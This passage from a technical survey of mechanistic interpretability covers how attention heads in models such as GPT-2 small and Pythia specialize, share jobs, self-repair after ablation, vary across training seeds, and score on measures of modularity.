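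Head 10.7 also shows how one job can look like several. In the name task, it lowers the logit of the right name. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would promote. Copy suppression explains both effects, and the head scores highest in GPT-2 small on both tests. A researcher who studied only these two tasks might have concluded that the head was polysemantic.

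Few other heads have been tested as thoroughly, and showing that a head attends selectively doesn't replace such a test. Balogh ran his three repetition-detecting heads on 761 passages of Wikipedia text and found that they attend 23 to 54 times as strongly to repeated tokens as to others. But his ablations hurt performance on sentences both with and without repetition.

### Splitting attention outputs into features

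If features share dimensions, a researcher needs a way to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *x* is the vector of activations, each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, and *b* is a constant. The coefficients $f_i(x)$ can't be negative, and training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately with as few non-zero coefficients as possible. In the example above, the activations (0.5, 0.87) equal both A + B and −C. Because −C would need a negative coefficient, a good dictionary would attribute the activations to A and B.

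Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to attention. They joined the outputs of all 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer into one vector, so each feature's direction consists of 12 slices, one per head. They estimated a head's share of a feature by dividing the length of its slice by the sum of all 12 lengths. If only two slices are non-zero, with lengths 0.8 and 0.6, the two heads get 57% and 43%. With this method, a feature can belong to several heads at once.

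For each of the model's 144 heads, researchers inspected the ten features with the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

To check one case without the autoencoder, they studied head 10.2, whose top features pointed to two behaviours: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicting the string of characters after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a dataset for each behaviour and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. On both datasets, removing head 10.2 raised the loss most. The characters in a link don't repeat earlier text, so copying can't explain both behaviours. This is good evidence that head 10.2 is polysemantic.

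The 90% figure is less certain. It rests on human judgement about which features are related, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed single-purpose heads whose pattern wasn't obvious from ten features. The features also mostly describe content, whereas a head's job may be an operation. A mover head that copies whatever other heads direct it to could have features for names, colours and countries, and so appear to have three jobs. Head 10.7 illustrates the risk of counting jobs this way, but the result for head 10.2 suggests that the estimate isn't only an artefact.

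The same method revealed finer specialization among heads that had seemed redundant. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. When only one earlier token matches, head 5.5 gives about 0.7 of its attention to the predicted token, while head 5.1 gives less than 0.3. Head 5.1 gives more than 0.7 once two or more tokens match. On natural text, Kissane and colleagues replaced one token of a two-token match so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43. Induction is therefore spread over several heads that do related but different things.

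They also worked out how the circuit for names represents the position of the repeated name, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. Three features in layer 5 were active on a repeated name that had earlier come just before or just after the word "and". This suggested that the model records only whether the name came before or after "and".

To test the idea, they took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name from other prompts and inserted them into the original run. They measured the correct name's lead over the repeated name on a scale where zeroing these outputs scores 0% and leaving them alone scores 100%. The lead was still 93% when the other prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name's first mention on the same side of "and". It was only 43% when the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside". Head-by-head analysis had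 missed this signal, and the autoencoder made it easy to find.

### Faults of the features

The main weakness of sparse autoencoders is that they reproduce activations only approximately. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output in GPT-2 small with the autoencoder's version, the model kept 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit, depending on the layer. These percentages are measured against zeroing the whole output, which can damage a model badly, so the loss at 76% may be considerable. In samples of 30 features per layer, 60% to 97% made sense to a human reader.

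An autoencoder can also impose a structure that the model doesn't have, because it represents activations as sums of a few fixed directions whether or not the model does. Kissane and colleagues warn that some features may be misleading. Gao and colleagues caution that circuits built from learned features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's own mechanisms. The coefficients can be wrong even when the directions are right, because the autoencoder computes each one with a single dot product and a threshold. In the example, using the feature directions themselves for the dot products would give A and B coefficients of 0.5 each instead of 1.

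An autoencoder trained on an attention layer's output describes what the heads wrote, but it doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

Researchers now disagree about whether MLP blocks need to be analysed through learned features rather than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly through neurons. If this holds up, a behaviour can be explained with about as few neurons as learned features. But the same neuron can help explain many behaviours, so the result doesn't show that neurons are single-purpose.

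### Directions inside a head

Another way to look inside a head needs no trained dictionary. Any matrix splits mathematically into a sum of simple terms, its singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

For the matrix that determines what a head writes, each term detects one input direction, $u_k$, and writes one direction, $v_k$, to the stream with strength $\sigma_k$. The $u_k$ are all perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$.

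Ahmad and colleagues applied this to every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small and learned a number between 0 and 1 for each term. A term with a 1 works normally, while a term with a 0 takes its value from a corrupted prompt. Training favoured keeping few terms while matching the original model's predictions. On the name task, keeping about 9% of the terms gave the same answer as the full model on 77% of prompts, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. The approach worked less well on the task of predicting a later year, where about 5% of the terms matched the full model's answer on only 33% of prompts.

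They then examined head 9.6, a name mover, and described three of its directions:

- One separates names from actions. It averages +3.5 on names such as "Mary" and −4.4 on words such as "went" and "gave".
- One picks out names, and does so more strongly at the first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.
- One is 20 to 25 times as strong on the first token of a text as on any other token.

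The directions that respond to names could be two parts of one job, since a name mover has to find names. The first-token direction looks more like a separate function, but it also appears in head 10.0 and doesn't depend on the task, so it may have little to do with what either head contributes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. These results show that a head has internal parts, but they don't show that its features are in superposition, because perpendicular directions don't interfere.

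### If the specialized unit is a feature

If the most specialized units are features or directions rather than whole heads, a head's label describes only one part of what the head does on one kind of text. Ablating the head removes all its functions at once, which may be why ablation hurts unrelated tasks. Editing the head's weights can also disturb functions that the experimenter never examined.

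Features that share a head are also not independent, because they share a single set of attention weights, which add up to 1 at each position. If head 10.2 gives 0.8 of its attention to an earlier digit, only 0.2 is left for anything else. Its functions can therefore run at full strength on different texts, but not necessarily at the same position. Neurons in an MLP block have no such limit, although they share the dimensions of the residual stream.

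A feature is also a poor candidate for a processor. Kissane and colleagues found a feature that is active when earlier text suggests that "board" comes next, for example when "black" appears after an earlier mention of "blackboard". The feature represents the result of a match that one or more heads find through attention. In workspace theories, a module is distinct from the contents it produces, and features resemble the contents. If these models have modules, those modules would have to include the heads and neurons that compute a feature, and the same heads and neurons could belong to several modules.

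### Models trained with few weights

Developers can train a model that has less opportunity to tangle its features, rather than untangle a finished one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few dimensions of the stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions.

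They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

The circuit for closing strings has two neurons and one attention head. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. At the end of the string, the head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, so the model writes the matching mark. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them.

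Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far to determine whether to close a nested list with two brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model fail, which it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests the two kinds of model share some mechanisms.

Some neurons in the sparse models are still polysemantic, however, and in harder tasks concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other things. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't match the model's "true computations". This is a reasonable worry, because the search favors any small set of parts that gets the answer when the rest is frozen, whether or not the intact model relies on it. Gao and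 colleagues found that removing a circuit's parts severely damages performance on the task, so the parts are necessary, but this doesn't prove that they work in the intact model as they do alone.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights in the MLP blocks. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". The places matching a rule had to account for most of the weight's effect, and all other places for little of it.

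Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule holds leaves the loss 0.0001 above its original value, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead recovers 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights whose rule passed.

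| Model | Same text the rule came from | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| The same design with ordinary weights | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between sparse and ordinary models is wider under the strictest test, so it is unlikely to come from rules that passed by chance. But even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights fail that test. Some of them may have a role that the rules can't express, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't refer to meaning. A passing rule shows when a weight matters, but not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights responded to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so even a neuron with an apparently simple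 job had weights with narrower jobs.

Sparse models are easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, sparser models are less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

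They have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This is a preliminary result on a small model and a simple task. For now, sparse training shows that transformers can work with more specialized parts, while ordinary training seems to favour parts that do several jobs.

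## Does the specialization survive retraining, scaling and damage?

Most of the findings so far come from fully trained models, each from a single training run. They leave open whether a head keeps its function as training continues, whether a similar head would appear in a retrained or larger model, and whether the model can still perform the function without that head. On the whole, the functions are more stable than the particular heads that perform them.

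### Jobs that move between heads during training

Induction heads form abruptly early in training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat in "the marinated lamb" and an animal in "the friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in pairs of sentences like these, and how well the distances predict people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 52% in Pythia-410M and a human benchmark of 64%.

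Pythia-14M had nearly reached its final score by step 2,000 of 143,000. Over the same steps, two heads in layer 3 (3.1 and 3.2) began to attend strongly to the word before "lamb". By the end of training, head 3.2 gave that word 76% of its attention on average.

A head that always attends to the previous token would behave similarly, so Rivière and Trott altered the sentences. When they wrote "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.2 attended mainly to "of", and only head 3.1 still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to it. Neither 3.1 nor 3.2 resolves ambiguity in general, but Pythia-410M contained a few heads, such as 1.7 and 1.14, that attended to the clue regardless of its position or part of speech.

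To test whether the models needed these heads, Rivière and Trott zeroed the matrices that compute their queries and keys, which makes a head attend equally to every token available to it. In Pythia-14M, this removed about 21% more of the model's score than doing the same to other heads in the layer. In Pythia-410M, ablating the most consistent heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, and in the last layer the effect was no larger than that of ablating control heads. The model whose heads had the more general function therefore depended on them less. One likely reason is that Pythia-410M has 384 heads, 16 times as many as Pythia-14M, so their functions may overlap.

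Ablating head 3.1 in Pythia-14M hurt performance early in training, while ablating head 3.2 hurt it later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton".

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and found that attention heads can gain and lose functions. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads did not fall.

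The next question is whether the model still solves the task in the same way after such a change. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the task with Mary and John, where the circuit in Pythia-160M resembles the one in GPT-2 small: induction heads inform S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. For each connection, they used path patching to compute

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could supply the same input}}$$

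For the connection between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, for example, the expected heads' share is measured against the total for all heads before the name movers. If the model had switched to another method, this share would have been smaller. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

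This is good evidence that the method persists when the particular heads carrying it out change. But the test identified the heads anew at each checkpoint by what they did, so it shows only that some heads fill each role. The function found in head 4.6 did not stay there, so it doesn't belong to that head. The task is also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may give different results. The set of components in the circuit was more stable in larger models, although on one of their four tasks, choosing between "he" and "she", it could still change considerably late in training.

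### Why heads specialize one after another

A mathematical model by Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, suggests how this could happen. It has one attention layer with *H* heads. Each input is a short sequence of vectors that are pure noise, except that one of them also contains a hidden signal, and the layer must return that one. Head *h* compares every vector $x_\ell$ with its own learned vector $k_h$, and the layer averages the heads' outputs:

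$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \sum_\ell \alpha_{h\ell}\, x_\ell, \qquad \alpha_{h\ell} = \text{softmax}_\ell (k_h \cdot x_\ell)$$

Suppose the signal always contains a direction A, plus a direction B that is positive in half of the sequences and negative in the rest. All the heads first turn towards A, because it helps on every sequence. They separate later, some towards A + B and others towards A − B. For vectors of *D* numbers, the shared phase takes on the order of *D* examples, and specialization takes on the order of *D* log *D*. In a simulation with *D* = 10,000, the heads began to align with A after about one unit of training time and to separate after about ten. If the signal has several directions of different strength, the heads learn them in order from strongest to weakest.

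The heads are interchangeable until they specialize, and only chance differences in their starting values and in the training examples determine which function each head learns. If large models behave similarly, a second training run should produce the same functions in different heads.

The model also gives a possible explanation for redundancy. Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head that has found nothing relevant still copies something, which adds noise to the output. Heads with ordinary softmax also tend to learn mixtures of directions rather than a single direction each. Sagitova and colleagues instead divided each head's scores by a total over all heads, so that a head with low scores contributes almost nothing. With this change, each head tended to learn a single direction. On a task with images of handwritten digits, heads with the new normalization learned distinct digits, while ordinary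 heads each learned a mixture.

How cleanly heads specialize may therefore depend on a detail of the architecture. However, this model is very different from a language model because it has no residual stream, no MLP blocks and no second layer to use the first one's output. Sagitova and colleagues also note that redundant heads do almost no harm in a related model of in-context learning.

### The same model with another random seed

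Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how closely heads correspond across training runs. They trained 26 versions of small GPT-like models, repeating the training 50 times for those with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 times for those with 12. Within each version, only the random seed changed. They then ran 100 prompts through the models and compared the attention weights of each head *h* with those of every head *j* in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. A head's stability is its best match in each other run *n*, averaged over all *N* − 1 of them:

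$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{j}\, \text{similarity}(h, j_n)$$

A head's stability is the average of its best-match scores across training runs. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The first and last layers were generally the most stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, because most heads had their best match at a similar depth.

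A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can score fairly high, for example if both give much of their attention to the first token. Several heads in one run can also match the same head in another, so a high score does not establish a one-to-one correspondence. The score compares only where heads attend, not what they copy. It also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which suggests it would be lower on ordinary documents.

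The instability comes partly from how the models are trained. Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights were less stable. Training with AdamW, which keeps weights small, clearly increased stability in the deeper models and barely changed their performance. Researchers' choice of training method can therefore help a function appear in a similar head each time they train a model.

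Bali and colleagues warn that the heads that matter most may be the hardest to reproduce. In their ablations, unstable heads mattered relatively more in later layers, but the correlations within layers were small and noisy, so the evidence is weak. They also found that the residual stream was consistently more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. This finding seems more solid, though they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Models trained from different seeds may reach similar internal states by dividing the work among their heads differently.

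Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for previous-token heads in Pythia models trained with different seeds. The heads appeared at similar points in training but in different places in the network, and their location varied even more between models of different sizes. Rivière and Trott examined nine seeds of Pythia-14M. In every run, attention to the disambiguating word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

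Individual neurons seem to reappear much less often when a model is retrained. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models.

### Larger models

Types of head carry over to larger models better than individual heads do. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in Pythia models of every size they examined. The main steps of the circuit for names were also the same, although larger models used duplicate-token heads and Pythia-160M did not. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and average number of circuit components ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks.

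The same kind of head can have a different effect in another family of models. Copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small on the name task but help Pythia models. In Pythia models, both names already have high logits by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often.

A claim such as "head 9.6 in GPT-2 small moves names" describes one trained copy of one model. The claim that models of this type develop name-mover heads has broader support, but almost all of it comes from a few families of fairly small models and a handful of simple tasks.

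### Self-repair after damage

If a function belonged to a single head, ablating the head should cost the model everything the head contributed. Often it costs less. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, but replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowers that logit by only 1.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as self-repair:

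$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -1.2 - (-2.0) = 0.8$$

Later parts of the model have made up for 0.8 of the loss. The table shows at least two quite different processes that could produce this number.

| Case | Head | Later component before ablation | Later component after ablation | Change in the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
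| Counterweight | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |

In the backup case, another component takes over part of the head's job, so both components should be credited with it. In the counterweight case, a later component was already cancelling part of the head's output and stops when there is nothing to cancel. No component has taken over the job, and the head's net contribution was only 1.2 to begin with.

The backup name movers of GPT-2 small are the best-known example of takeover. Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find them. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads by the damage from ablating each one alone, a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the heads by how much more they matter once the three main name movers are gone raises this to 94%.

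Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads also move names on general text. When they gave the backups the stream vector that the main name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to detect that the job needs doing does it and then writes a signal that it is done. On this view, the main name movers are main only because they come first. In support, they found that adding a head's own output to its input makes some heads contribute less, as if the job were already done. Other heads contribute more, though, and Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative. They also observed informally that the model doesn't seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads, whose work may be too basic to leave to whichever head detects the need first.

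Self-repair also occurs when models recall facts and when whole attention layers are removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model during factual recall and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the logit of the model's leading prediction, so these blocks may act as counterweights. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network during training, so ordinary training seems sufficient to produce them.

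Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on a million tokens of varied text. In several model families, the rest of the model compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, an effect called self-repair. This compensation was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron at all, only layer normalization, which divides the final stream vector by a scaling factor *S* proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the vector, the factor falls to *S′*, and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the answer's logit is then

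$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the answer's logit is 20, the head contributes 2.0 of it, and the normalization scale before ablation (*S*) is 2% larger than the scale after it (*S′*). The logit changes by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 2.0 = −1.64 instead of −2.0, so normalization alone repairs 0.36. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they give the same 30% as a share of the *repair*, which would be a smaller amount. Zero ablation distorts the scale most. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalization could respond, zeroing the head's output sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had contributed positively to it.

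Another part of the repair comes from individual MLP neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Llama 7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in an MLP block often made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. Many of the neurons that repaired most had been lowering the answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons involved varied between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

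*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, components that already opposed the ablated ones before any damage. The study proposes a rule for how much a head's response should change with the size of an ablation, and the seven heads that follow it on the name task are all counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes more of the repair to other components. After ten retrieval heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, the model repaired 0.97 logits, 0.51 of which came from components other than the copy-suppression heads, the most obvious counterweights. With twenty or more heads ablated, these other components repaired at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads.

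The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.51 is the net change in all the other heads and MLP blocks, so it counts both neurons that stop opposing the answer and heads that start supporting it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found self-repair after storing the weights of retrieval heads in Pythia-410M in 4 bits each. This weakens the heads but leaves them active, so self-repair is not just a by-product of deleting a component.

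A small ablation effect does not necessarily mean that a head is unused or redundant, because later components may have been suppressing its output. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the later components before and after the ablation, which most studies of specialized heads have not done.

### How many heads can a model lose?

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network, so it can test the effect of losing many heads at once. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues identified heads in translation models that specialize in position, syntax or rare words, and according to Tan and colleagues, they could remove most of the others with a negligible loss of quality. In one English-to-Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the source text, and its score on the standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.15 points. The specialized heads were the last to be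 removed. Paul Michel and colleagues got broadly similar results when they ablated BERT's heads the same year.

This is good historical evidence that heads differ greatly in importance, and the order of removal supports the labels that Voita and colleagues gave the heads. Some of the 38 removed heads may have shared a job with heads that remained, so their removal doesn't show that they did nothing. The procedure also kept training the model while it removed heads, so the remaining heads could have learned the work of the removed ones.

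Average scores can also hide damage. A head that lowers the loss by 0.5 on 1% of texts improves the average by only 0.005, so a pruning method based on the average will treat it as nearly useless. Rushing and Nanda found that heads have much of their direct effect on a small share of tokens, so they measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most.

In a recent study, Tan and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that mattered most for retrieving information from long texts. They kept ordinary attention in those heads and gave the rest linear attention, which takes much less computation on long texts but is worse at exact copying. With ordinary attention in one head out of eight, the model did about as well on long texts as a design that kept it in one layer out of four. This suggests that exact retrieval can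 be concentrated in a small set of heads if developers choose the set by function. It doesn't show that the other heads were idle before the change, because the model needed further training afterward.

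## How modular are transformers by quantitative measures?

If functions are more stable than the heads that perform them, the specialized unit in a transformer may be a group of components. Researchers have two ways to measure how well a network divides into such groups. *Structural modularity* means that the weights connect components strongly within each group and weakly between groups. *Functional modularity* concerns what the groups do, such as which inputs they respond to and which abilities the network loses without them.

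A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular, since two groups of neurons with no connections between them could both do the same job. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites evidence that even very sparse connections between parts of a network don't always make the parts process different information. By most measurements, trained networks are more modular than expected by chance, but how modular they appear depends heavily on the method.

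### Two scores for a division into groups

The two most common scores treat a network as a graph, in which the nodes are neurons or heads and each edge has a weight for the strength of the connection. The *normalized cut* adds up, over the groups, the share of each group's connections that lead out of it:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges between group $X_i$ and the rest of the network. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ sums the weights of the edges at each node in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. A low score means the network is modular.

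*Newman's Q*, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed, compares the connections inside each group with what chance would put there:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \frac{\text{in}(X_i)}{\text{vol}(V)} - \left( \frac{\text{vol}(X_i)}{\text{vol}(V)} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $\text{in}(X_i)$ is the weight inside the group, again counted from both ends, and $\text{vol}(V)$ is the volume of the whole network. A high score means a modular network.

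Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and an edge joins 3 to 4, with every edge having weight 1. Each triangle has a volume of 7, of which 6 comes from its internal edges and 1 from the edge between the triangles, so the normalized cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. Each triangle's internal connections make up 6/14 of the network's volume, compared with 1/4 expected by chance, so Q is 2 × (6/14 − 1/4), or about 0.36.

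| Division | Normalized cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 2/7, about 0.29 | 0.36 |
| {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} | 10/7, about 1.43 | −0.21 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6} | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| All six nodes together | 0 | 0 |

In the second division, only the edges 1–2 and 5–6 stay inside a group, so 5/7 of each group's connections lead outside it. The last row shows how the scores differ. Merging groups never raises the normalized cut, so the experimenter has to choose the number of groups in advance. Q is 0 when all nodes are in one group, so it can be used to compare divisions with different numbers of groups.

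### Trained networks against random ones

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied the normalized cut to multilayer perceptrons that classify small images. These networks have only fully connected layers, including four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Late in training, the experimenters pruned 90% of the weights. They used the absolute value of each remaining weight as the strength of the edge between two neurons, and an algorithm divided each network into four clusters with a low normalized cut.

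Any uneven set of weights can produce some clustering by chance. The experimenters therefore made 320 copies of each network, shuffled the weights within each layer of the copies, and clustered those too. Each row of the table gives the average normalized cut for ten networks, trained with or without dropout.

| Images | Dropout | Trained networks | Shuffled copies | Networks with a lower cut than all their copies |
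|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Networks with random starting weights scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so compared with them, training and pruning made the networks more modular on every set of images. The shuffled copies are a stricter baseline. Half of the networks trained on animals and vehicles without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

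The divisions are weak in absolute terms. The cut divided by the number of clusters is the average share of a cluster's connections that lead out of it. This share is 50% for a score of 2.00 and 43% for the best row. The 2020 study describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The study also trained networks on random images with random labels. Networks that couldn't learn the labels were generally no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Ten networks trained without dropout on a smaller set of images memorized the labels, and each had a lower cut than all of its shuffled copies. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning something, not from the training procedure alone.

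*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) replaced this study. It used 12 clusters and added convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But medium-sized networks trained without pruning were no more clusterable than at the start of training.

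Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they showed networks two small images side by side. Some networks had to add the two class numbers, which encourages processing the images separately, while others saw two images of the same class. The networks that had to add were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms, so the results only partly support the idea.

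These results are only indirect evidence about transformers. In a multilayer perceptron, each weight connects a neuron to one in the next layer. The same graph can't be built for a transformer's MLP blocks, because each block reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so no weight directly connects two blocks. The most similar networks in the study were ResNets, image networks whose layers also add to a running total, and they were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Ordinary training can therefore produce clusters in this kind of design, but this result doesn't show how strong they are in a language model.

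### Do clusters in the weights have separate functions?

A cluster found from a network's weights may not be a specialized part. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested such clusters in image networks. They divided each network into 16 or 32 clusters, removed one cluster's neurons from one layer, and compared the damage with the damage from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

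An unusually large number of the clusters were more important than the random groups, but the typical cluster often was not. Hod and colleagues use an average that equals 1 when clusters and random groups do equal damage. For clusters found from the weights of the whole network, this average was about 1.2 in one ImageNet network and 0.68 in a network trained on the animals and vehicles.

They also tested whether removing a cluster hurt performance on some classes of image much more than on others. It mostly did not, and clusters tended to be less specific to a class than random groups. They also generated the image that most strongly activated each cluster. In most networks, a single image could activate a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group. This suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related features, such as a texture that occurs in many classes. Clusters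 based on the correlation between neurons' activations gave broadly similar results to those based on weights.

Lange and colleagues defined modules by function instead. They trained 249 usable small networks to recognize handwritten digits, scored the similarity of each pair of neurons in a layer, and searched for the division into modules with the highest Q. Four of their eight similarity measures are *upstream*, comparing how the two neurons respond to inputs, and four are *downstream*, comparing how the neurons affect the output.

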